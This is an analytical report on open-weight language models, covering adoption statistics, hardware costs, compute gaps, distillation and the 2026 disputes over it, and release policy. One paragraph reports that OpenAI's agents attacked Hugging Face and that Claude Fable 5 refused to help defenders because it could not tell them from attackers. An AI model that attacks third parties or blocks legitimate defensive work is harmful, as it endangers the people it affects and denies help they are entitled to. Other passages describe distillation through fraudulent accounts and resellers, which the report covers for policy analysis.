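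Open models account for a much smaller share of firms than of tokens. Fortune (2026) reports that among business customers whose AI spending is tracked by Ramp, 6.1 percent of those that buy AI paid for model-serving platforms in July, up from 4.5 percent in January. This figure excludes firms that run open models only on their own servers. *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (Constellation Research, 2026) reports that about one in eight enterprise customers on Vercel's gateway ran an open-weight model in June. Since open models processed 29 percent of all tokens that month, a fairly small group of heavy users may account for much of the volume.

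Open models are ahead in surveys of developers. In May 2026, SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79 percent used open models, 71 percent used closed ones and half used both. The survey counts a developer who tries one small open model the same as one whose whole product depends on it.

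The same survey found that 73 percent of developers at large firms who already use closed models use them in production. The equivalent rate for open models is 57 percent. News reports often misstate these figures. Business Standard's article, for example, begins by stating that 73 percent of large enterprises have adopted closed AI and 57 percent use open models. Across firms of all sizes, the production rates are 63 percent for closed models and 51 percent for open ones. Multiplying these rates by the shares of developers who use each kind gives about 45 percent of developers with a closed model in production and 40 percent with an open one.

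Developers who use open models tend to attribute this gap to the difficulty of deploying, scaling and maintaining them, and to the cost of infrastructure, but rarely to performance.

### What downloads count

Download counts can only be used to compare open models with one another. They can't measure the open share of AI use, because nobody downloads closed models. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of leading open language models from Hugging Face by March 2026, including 1.15 billion of Chinese models and 723 million of American ones.

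Hugging Face records a download whenever a program requests a model's files, so automated software tests can download the same small model thousands of times. A company that copies a model once and serves it to a million customers may count as one download. To limit the effect of repeated automated downloads, Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day. For many of their comparisons, they also ignore downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching these models without really using them.

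Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are far from the frontier, account for about three quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data. Alibaba's Qwen family, which includes many small models, has nearly half of all downloads. But on OpenRouter, where people mostly use large models that someone else hosts, DeepSeek had the largest share of open-model tokens in January 2026. Lambert and Brand still find that downloads and other usage data follow the same broad trends, such as the shift from American to Chinese models.

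| Measure | Period | Open-weight share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter tokens | May–September 2025 | 21% | Nagle and Yue |
| OpenRouter revenue | May–September 2025 | 4% | Nagle and Yue |
| OpenRouter tokens | Late 2025 | About 33% | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| OpenRouter tokens, named models | June 2026 | 69% | Tunguz |
| Vercel tokens | July 2026 | 36% | Vercel |
| Vercel spending | July 2026 | 8.6% | Vercel |
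| Businesses paying for model-serving platforms | July 2026 | 6.1% | Fortune |
| Developers using open models | May 2026 | 79% (closed: 71%) | SlashData |

### Downloadable but hard to run

A computer has to hold a model's parameters in fast memory to run it at a useful speed. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take 671 gigabytes, and at half a byte each, which is less precise, they still take about 336. A good consumer graphics card has around 24 to 32 gigabytes. R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, which saves much calculation but little memory, because the next token may need different ones.

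Kimi K3 is much larger, so few people can run it, although anyone with enough disk space can keep a copy. Its files take up about 1.56 terabytes even in a compressed format of roughly half a byte per parameter. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's suggested set-up uses at least 64 AI chips. The makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, recommend at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and several machines for commercial traffic.

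Mozilla's report shows how much capability users lose to these limits. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best open model of any size was two or three points behind the leading closed models around the start of September 2026. In Mozilla's hardware chart, the best open model that fits on one server scores 52.6, 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 40, 23 points below. Even a model that fits on a single chip may need more than a home computer. Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small, for example, needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory.

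The best evidence for home computers dates from August 2025, when Epoch AI found that frontier performance reaches models small enough for a consumer graphics card within a year. Epoch's list of work on open-weight models showed no update to this finding by late November 2026. The finding predates Kimi K3 by eleven months, and it may not hold for long tasks with many steps, which have since become a main use of AI.

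The penetration fraction therefore depends on the user's hardware. In the earlier illustration, with a four-month doubling time, it was 50 percent for the best open model. For someone limited to a consumer graphics card, with a lag of twelve months, it would be 12.5 percent.

People without the hardware can pay a company to run the model for them. Nagle and Yue found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3, and this competition is a large part of why open models are cheap. OpenAI's GPT-5, in contrast, was available only from OpenAI and Microsoft. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) tested several hosts and found that the same model varied between them in speed, reliability and answer quality. More expensive hosts were generally faster, but their answers were not reliably better. Hosts can also refuse customers, just as closed developers can.

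### How to forecast adoption

An adoption forecast needs estimates of how much users save by switching to open-weight models, how much switching costs them, and how much of the market could eventually switch.

Nagle and Yue found average prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, a difference of $1.63. Suppose, for illustration, that switching costs a company $20,000 in rewriting prompts, testing the new model and retraining staff. A company that uses a billion tokens a month would save $1,630 a month and recover that cost in about a year, while one that uses 100 billion would recover it in about four days. Heavy users therefore have the most reason to switch first, so open models' share of tokens can rise well before the share of customers using them does.

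A company that needs a year to recover its costs may also have to switch models again before it has saved anything. On Vercel's gateway, 81 percent of the tokens in July 2026 went to models that were not on it six months earlier.

Changing models takes one line of code on a gateway, but it can be much harder for a company that has built its tools and data storage around one provider. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that this kind of dependence can grow even while token prices fall.

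Price alone predicts adoption poorly. Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10 percent lower price is associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. Nagle and Yue found that open models were used 63 to 88 percent less than closed models with similar prices and test scores. In the summer of 2025, a Qwen model beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and coding at about a tenth of the price, yet GPT-4.1 had far more users. This comparison leaves out reliability, trust and the cost of switching, so it doesn't show that GPT-4.1's users chose badly.

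Forecasters often describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped saturation curve:

s(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here s(t) is the open share at time t, K is the ceiling it eventually reaches, r is the speed of adoption, and t₀ is when the share reaches half of K. The share grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off as it approaches K.

The ceiling matters most for a forecast to 2030, and it is hard to estimate from early data. Vercel's figures for April, June and July 2026 (11, 29 and 36 percent) fit such a curve exactly if the ceiling is about 43 percent. That curve gives 40 percent for August, but the share reached 62 percent on 22 August, according to Constellation Research. The 62 percent figure is for a single day and may cover more developers than the monthly figures, but a ceiling of 43 percent already looks far too low. The 30 percent balance that Aubakirova and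 colleagues saw on OpenRouter went out of date just as quickly.

A better way to estimate the ceiling on open-model use is to ask how many tasks an open model can do well enough. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95 percent of companies' queries (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). This is a guess, but the reasoning behind it is plausible because most office work doesn't need the strongest model.

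### Why adoption cannot stand in for capability

If open models are good enough for most work, their share of usage can keep rising even when they get no closer to the frontier. This seems to have happened in 2026. Between late 2025 and June 2026, open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens doubled. Over roughly the same period, Epoch AI's estimate of how far they lag the frontier rose from three months to four, and the lag on the 17-benchmark count grew too. Anyone judging capability by token share would have wrongly concluded that open models were catching up fast.

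Capability affects adoption. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites research by Demirer and colleagues, who found that the open and closed shares on one marketplace move with the models' relative prices and capabilities. A forecast of the capability gap therefore helps in forecasting adoption. Usage figures alone can't be used to forecast the capability gap, because a rise in usage could come from a price cut, easier switching or a better model.

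Open models can also affect the market without anyone using them. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* describes how a customer can demand a lower price from a closed provider because a good open model exists. It cites industry reports that DeepSeek has set the level of Chinese prices since early 2025, even for customers who never switched to it.

Usage share is least useful for judging the risk of misuse. A criminal group that runs one copy of a capable model on rented chips adds almost nothing to the totals on OpenRouter, Vercel or Hugging Face.

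## How developers with less computing power keep up

Most leading open-weight developers have much less computing power, or compute, for training and running AI models than the leading closed developers, yet the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

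In the Epoch essay, Anson Ho considers three ways a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference. It can find better methods before they do, copy their methods, or train on the outputs of their models. For each, he asks whether it helps that lab more than it helps the leaders, because a method that doubles everyone's training efficiency leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

### Finding better methods first

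Developers with few chips have good reason to use them efficiently. DeepSeek, for example, developed a way for models to process long texts with less memory, and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power. A lab with small training runs can also take more risks on untested ideas, because a failed run wastes less computing power.

But testing ideas takes compute too, and Epoch AI finds that AI labs spend most of their compute on experiments. Some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, so a lab with more chips can test more of them in large models. Richer labs also pay better. Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for living costs, OpenAI and Anthropic pay about twice as much.

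Some methods also save more compute in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, and that the combined gain from all the improvements studied exceeds 20,000-fold when extrapolated to 10^23. The extrapolated figure is very uncertain because none of the experiments went beyond 10^18 operations, but the rise within the tested range already favours developers with more compute.

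Google and OpenAI developed the Transformer, the scaling laws that guide how large a model to train, and the first reasoning models. Ho concludes that the search for new methods probably favours the richer labs, so it can't explain why other labs stay so close behind them.

### Copying the leaders' methods

Copying takes fewer resources than inventing because the copier avoids many failed experiments. Just knowing that something is possible can also persuade a lab to fund it.

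In one case, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. The team knew only the outline of the design of Google DeepMind's similar system, AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2, and Ho estimates that it took about half as much compute.

Reasoning models spread faster, with several labs releasing their own within months of OpenAI's o1, some using several times less training compute. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations and, very speculatively, that o1 took ten times as many. But Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. If so, labs with more compute copy at least as fast as those with less.

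Cloutier and colleagues describe the gap as a cycle in which a leading lab jumps ahead with a new method and the others work out what it did. On their tests, open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, and 4.8 and 6 months to match the two closed models that began the current period of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each cycle, but they base this on only three cycles and chose the models and benchmarks for each one themselves.

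Ho doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap. A new training run takes perhaps three months, so even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would fall behind while it trained. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy what works. The richer labs can also read everything that open developers publish.

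Chinese labs may gain more from sharing than this comparison of individual companies suggests. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026), who works on the open Olmo models at the non-profit Ai2, writes that Chinese labs build openly on one another's work, while researchers in Silicon Valley swap secrets informally with friends. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, also credits this open ecosystem with keeping Chinese developers near the frontier despite their limited compute. The leaders can read the same papers, but sharing means that each lab with less compute doesn't have to run every experiment itself.

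### Distillation

In distillation, a developer prompts one model and trains another on its answers. The term originally referred only to training the second model to match the probability that the first gives to every possible next token. Closed services don't reveal these probabilities, so outsiders can train only on the text.

Distillation is the only one of Ho's three routes that clearly helps labs with less computing power more, because the lab with the strongest model has no better model to learn from. That lab can still distil its own large models into smaller ones.

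DeepSeek showed how much a student model can improve when it trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. It used 800,000 examples, or around 4 billion tokens, far fewer than the trillions used to train a model from scratch. The scores below are percentages, and the sizes count only the parameters a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics) | MATH | GPQA Diamond (science) |
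|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given GPQA score severalfold, and a given MATH score by orders of magnitude. Because the reduction varies so much between tests, no single benchmark can be used to measure it overall.

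*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports similarly uneven gains for a small Llama model trained on the outputs of closed models. On GSM8K's school math problems, the model scored 3 percent after training on questions and answers alone, and 52 to 55 percent after training on worked solutions from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. On the harder MATH benchmark, worked solutions raised the score only from 11 percent to between 12 and 16 percent.

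Broader comparisons suggest smaller savings. Epoch writes that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. The paper *Olmo 3* (2025) claims only that the reasoning model comes close to Qwen 3 32B with about a sixth of the tokens. Distillation was only one part of the training, so it could have contributed at most a sixfold saving.

*Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports that small models distilled from the Swiss Apertus project's own larger model took 2 to 10 times less compute to train than comparable small models. That figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model. The team also had access to the larger model's full output probabilities, which a lab distilling Claude or GPT would not have.

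Overall, Ho guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by "several times" but doesn't close it. He also expects distilled models to do worse outside the tests their developers had in mind, especially on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American research, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

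MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Lambert estimates in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the total comes to 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. By comparison, one of Olmo 3's training stages used about 20 billion. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible, but it is almost a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its Qwen student models, so a well-chosen set of that size could still help with a particular skill.

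Lawfare reports that Anthropic later accused operators linked to Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of distillation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement".

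The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, without estimating how much the models improved. They also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, although GPT-5 came out months after both. They may mean later versions of V3 and R1, but they don't say so.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in an interview for Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not quantify them precisely. By late October, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that these disclosures don't measure the role of distillation in China's AI sector.

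China rejects the accusations and has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. The same article cites a report of distillation in the other direction, in which the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, from China's Moonshot, among other models, to generate early training data for its model Inkling.

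### Whether reinforcement learning makes distillation matter less

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Lambert argues that this limits what a teacher model can contribute, because the student has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute.

A teacher model mainly helps before reinforcement learning, by supplying worked examples that get the student model started. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026), Lambert says distillation was worth more when developers did little reinforcement learning. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that open models may be easier to learn from than closed ones.

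Beren Millidge (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, similarly thinks that cutting Chinese labs off from American models would not hamper them greatly, since they could pay Chinese experts to write worked examples for training. American labs already buy such data from human experts, though it costs far more than a model's answers. Millidge also points out that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without any worked examples to start from. This worked, but it was less efficient and somewhat erratic.

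DeepSeek's results give reason to doubt this argument. The company trained Qwen models on R1's answers, without reinforcement learning, and the 32-billion-parameter one still scored within 10 points of R1 on all three tests. A student model can therefore learn much of what its teacher gained from reinforcement learning without repeating that training. Klein makes the same point about Claude, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in it, as Lambert has an interest in open models.

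A teacher model can also grade a student model's attempts. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader for reinforcement learning. Lambert replies that the number of samples was very small and that using the strongest models as graders would be too expensive.

He does accept that distillation is probably very useful when a model enters a new field, such as advanced physics. Reinforcement learning can't start until a model sometimes succeeds, and examples from a teacher model can get it to that point. Since the leading labs keep moving into new fields, distillation may remain valuable even if it makes up a smaller part of training.

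Outsiders know little about how Moonshot trained Kimi K3. The US agencies say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train it, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the disagreement.

### The lag that compute alone would predict

The effect of a compute gap on the lag can be estimated from how quickly training becomes more efficient. Suppose a leading lab trains a model with compute C. Better methods and data divide the compute needed for the same capability by a each year, so after t years it takes C / a^t. A lab with G times less compute has C / G, and it can match the model once

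C / a^t = C / G

This gives a^t = G, and therefore

t = ln(G) / ln(a)

The result is in years. If a is 10, a lab with a tenth of the compute is one year behind.

Researchers disagree widely about *a*, the factor by which the compute needed for a given performance falls each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, which makes *a* roughly 3. They looked only at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. In the December 2025 paper behind Epoch's capability index, Ho and colleagues estimated *a* at about 6, excluding models they knew to be distilled.

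*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025), an analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest estimates. For each of several score levels, Scher tracked the least compute that any model had needed to reach it. That compute fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by about 60-fold a year when averaged with weights for his confidence in each level.

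The table applies these values to a tenfold compute gap. The lags are illustrations, not published estimates. The last column assumes that the lab with less compute also increases its compute fivefold a year, as explained below.

| Yearly efficiency gain (a) | Source | Lag with fixed compute | Lag with growing compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 25 months | 10 months |
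| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 15 months | 8 months |
| 16 | Scher, median | 10 months | 6 months |
| 60 | Scher, weighted average | 7 months | 5 months |

Each value of a is very uncertain. Epoch AI lists 95 percent intervals of 1.5 to 64 for the first and 2 to 50 for the second. Scher's rates for individual score levels run from 2 to about 30,000. A critic suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated his results. Without them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. Scher's best guess, which takes other research into account, is 20, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Ho's best guess is 10, with an interval from 2 to 50. That interval would put the lag with fixed compute between 7 and 40 months.

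Falling prices don't narrow this down much. The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that this also reflects cheaper hardware, pricing decisions and extra training that makes models cheaper to run. Adjusted for hardware, the algorithmic part is close to the rate for pre-training, near the bottom of the range. *The Closing Window* (2026) still gives a range of 3 to 60.

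The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measures how fast later developers can reproduce an existing capability, which they can do by copying and distilling. In their two papers, Ho and colleagues aim to measure improvements in training itself. Scher's figures are better suited to forecasting the lag, but they already include the benefit of distillation, so adding it separately would count it twice.

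### Why the observed lag is shorter

With fixed compute, the predicted lags are 7 to 25 months, mostly longer than the four to eight months that evaluators found for open models overall in the first half of 2026. Efficiency would have to improve a thousandfold a year for a tenfold compute gap to produce a lag of only four months.

Much of the difference comes from treating the poorer lab's compute as fixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If the gap between the labs stays tenfold, the poorer lab's compute grows just as fast. With g as this yearly growth, the formula becomes

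t = ln(G) / (ln(a) + ln(g))

For g = 5, the predicted lag is 5 to 10 months, which overlaps with the observed range before accounting for any other factors. But fivefold growth may be too high for recent models, since Ho notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. With slower growth, the lag would fall between the values in the table's two columns.

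Distillation could account for the rest. If it cuts the compute needed to a third, in line with Ho's "several times", the effective gap would fall from 10 to 3.3 and the lag from eight months to about four. This assumes a = 6, the estimate that excludes known distilled models.

A smaller compute gap would have the same effect. The tenfold figure compares everything the companies spend on compute, including experiments and serving customers, so the gap between individual training runs may be smaller or larger. Scher cites an estimate of 3.8 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, while the largest runs have probably passed 10^26, more than 25 times as much. However, the largest runs don't always produce the best models. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute.

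Post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, can also produce sudden gains that yearly averages don't show. Early reasoning models were roughly ten times as efficient as earlier models on some mathematics and science tests. If R1 needed a tenth of o1's compute about four months later, efficiency improved at a rate of several hundredfold a year, which nobody expects to last. Open developers catch up quickly when a method is new and takes little compute to copy.

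Finally, some of the difference may not be real. Tuning to public benchmarks shortens the measured lag, and a true lag of eight months would fit a = 6 without any help from distillation. Several combinations of these causes produce the same short lag, so we can't tell from it whether Chinese labs depend on American models, as the US agencies claim.

### What could change by 2030

The lag grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, so only a large change in the gap affects the lag much. Widening the gap from tenfold to a hundredfold would double the predicted lag. At a = 6 and fivefold yearly growth, each doubling of the gap adds about two and a half months. Lambert has wondered whether this relationship is why the leaders' much greater resources have given them such a small advantage.

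American companies are now building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each and hold millions of chips. US export controls restrict what Chinese companies can buy, and Chinese chipmakers are behind. According to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, the United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and China has 14 percent. This gap of about five to one is smaller than the one between the companies Epoch compared. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

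Export controls can lengthen the lag by keeping Chinese compute low and by slowing its growth. If that growth stopped, the lag for a lab a tenth the size of the leader would rise from 8 months to 15 at a = 6. Smuggling and renting chips abroad weaken the controls. In testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Chan described China's drive to become self-sufficient in semiconductors, which could weaken them further. Epoch AI thinks the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years and finds the period after that much harder to predict. For open models, the gap also depends on whether a lab with plenty of compute publishes its weights.

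Limits on distillation are hard to enforce. The US agencies describe a grey market of resellers that hide who is using a model, and Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers also buy logs of other people's conversations. Several closed services hide their models' full reasoning, but *The Distillation Game* shows that student models still learn something from summaries of it. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, but this could also harm customers suspected by mistake.

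According to Fudan University, American labs have begun sharing information about these campaigns, and the White House has made the issue a priority. Lambert still thinks distillation is almost impossible to stop while companies sell access to their best models. Companies could limit access to selected customers, but they would lose revenue. If distillation is worth a threefold saving, ending it would add about four months to the lag under the same assumptions. The added lag would be shorter if Millidge is right that labs could replace the data.

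AI systems that help with research could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same, because the richest labs have the best models first and can run more copies of them. Ho thinks this advantage is noticeable but not yet decisive, and expects it to grow within a few years. If it made a leading lab's private methods three times as efficient, the lab's tenfold lead in compute would be equivalent to a thirtyfold lead, and the lag would rise from 8 months to 12 at a = 6.

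This assumes that the leaders can keep their new methods secret. If the methods leaked quickly, every lab's training would become more efficient and the lag could shrink instead. The poorer labs can also use AI in their research. According to the US agencies, MiniMax used Anthropic's Claude Code to write and review its internal software. But testing new methods at full scale would still take compute, and the richer labs would have more of it.

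## Who releases weights, and what could stop them

A lab that can match the frontier adds to the open-weight share only if it publishes its weights. Epoch AI treats whether labs will publish as a separate question from the compute gap, and probably a harder one, because companies keep changing their minds.

By Raschka's figures for 3 December 2026, the lag would rise from 93 days to 177 if only American labs published weights, even if Chinese labs could still build the same models. With a four-month doubling time, the penetration fraction would fall from 59 percent to 37 percent. These figures may understate the loss, because American open developers also use Chinese releases, as Thinking Machines did with Kimi K2.5.

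### The releases of 2025 and 2026

| Developer | Country | Notable open-weight releases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | R1 (January 2025), V3.2 (December 2025), V4 Pro (April 2026) |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025), K2.6 (April 2026), K3 (July 2026), K3.1 Pro (November 2026) |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 (June 2026), GLM-5.3 (August 2026) |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3 235B (July 2025) |
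| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) |
| Thinking Machines | United States | Inkling (2026) |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo (2026) |
| Mistral | France | Large 4 (November 2026) |

Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models — and the strongest US rivals* (2025) credits R1 with starting the wave of Chinese releases. At the end of 2025, no American or French open model matched the best Chinese ones. A year later, more companies outside China supply open models. PYMNTS reports that Moonshot and Mistral released the weights of their new flagships in the same week.

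A developer can release the weights of some models and withhold those of its best. In 2025, Alibaba released weights for Qwen models of almost every size up to 235 billion parameters, but not for the largest, Qwen3-Max. Forecasters who count Alibaba as an open developer will therefore overestimate what it adds to the open frontier.

A developer can also sell access to a new model first and publish the weights later, and the delay adds to the lag. If both the lag and the doubling time are four months, waiting three more months to publish lowers the penetration fraction from 50 to 30 percent.

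### Developers that changed course

Meta has changed course on releasing weights more than once. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing, as Epoch AI recounts, that open models protect privacy, become safer when many people examine them, and let outside developers improve Meta's work. Meta later reportedly discussed dropping its largest open model, Llama 4 Behemoth, for a closed one. Muse Spark, which succeeded Llama 4 in April 2026, was closed, although Meta was reportedly planning to offer open versions eventually. In August Meta released Muse Glimmer with open weights.

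The Chinese search company Baidu had committed to closed models, but it published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek's success as a reason.

Alibaba still keeps its top models closed. It launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 without releasing the weights (TecAdmin, 2026). The model is cheap despite being closed, at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, compared with $8 and $40 for Claude Fable 5.2. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, link the decision to export controls that China proposed in October. The controls may have contributed, but Alibaba had already kept Qwen3-Max closed a year before the proposal.

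### Why developers give models away

Chinese companies entered the market behind better-known American rivals. They gave up revenue by publishing their weights but won trust, users and brand recognition around the world, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Lambert expects further demand for open models from governments that want AI under national control, since most countries can only get started with such models. Some buyers refuse Chinese models for legal or reputational reasons, which leaves room for American and European ones.

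Developers earn little revenue from open-weight models because anyone with servers can sell access to them. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Companies that sell chips, servers or cloud services can profit from this competition even when the developer does not. A developer could keep more of the revenue with a licence that bars rival hosts, and the model would still count as open-weight.

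The leading American labs keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation, which published weights would make easier. The labs want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, proposes granting it if the labs release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

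Lambert doubts that the current number of open-model developers can last. He counts four serious providers of closed models and far more developers of open ones. Many customers set up an open model once and never replace it, so most new models never get tried. He expects many small and medium-sized developers to move into niches or find another business plan.

Lambert also foresees money trouble for the Chinese labs. According to 4o4 AI's summary of his predictions, he thought it could begin before the end of 2026 and affect the labs' models three to nine months later. If it began in December 2026, the effects would appear between March and September 2027. He does not predict a collapse, but he thinks being seen to keep up with the frontier is crucial to raising money. A lab that falls behind could therefore lose the funds it needs to catch up.

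Spending on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 rose quickly on Vercel's gateway in the summer of 2026, which suggests the strongest open models can earn money. But the Chinese labs' costs and supplies have since become less certain. Under a rule the US Commerce Department issued in November, American chip suppliers need permission to sell to data centres that rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 330 advanced Nvidia chips provide (VOA, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American AI companies are also clamping down on distillation. A lab short of chips and money has a strong reason to sell access to its best model instead of publishing it.

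### The American debate

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, officials and executives in the United States debated whether to restrict Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese companies for stealing American intellectual property, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reports that over 200 start-ups wrote to the administration on 22 July to oppose a ban. They feared a ban would weaken them and leave the market to a few giant companies.

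Two days later, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, published an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open models. The signatories argued that open weights lower costs, increase competition and give customers control over their own data. They accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but said that closed models can also be misused or fail, and that relying on only a few closed models makes these problems worse (full text in IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI*, 2026).

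An incident from the same month supports part of their case. When OpenAI's agents attacked it, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 and contained the attack quickly.

*Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed on the first day. OpenAI signed later, and Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not sign.

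IT-Online describes OpenAI and Anthropic as lobbying for more restrictions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he had taken no part in talks about banning Chinese models and that having more models was good. Anthropic's public complaints about Chinese labs are about distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic made it harder for users to extract Claude's reasoning. Neither these complaints nor the missing signature shows that Anthropic wants a ban on open weights.

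By mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese open-model company on the Entity List over distillation. American firms need a licence to export to organisations on this list. Zhou describes a narrower response made up of technical defences, bans on government purchases and support for American open models.

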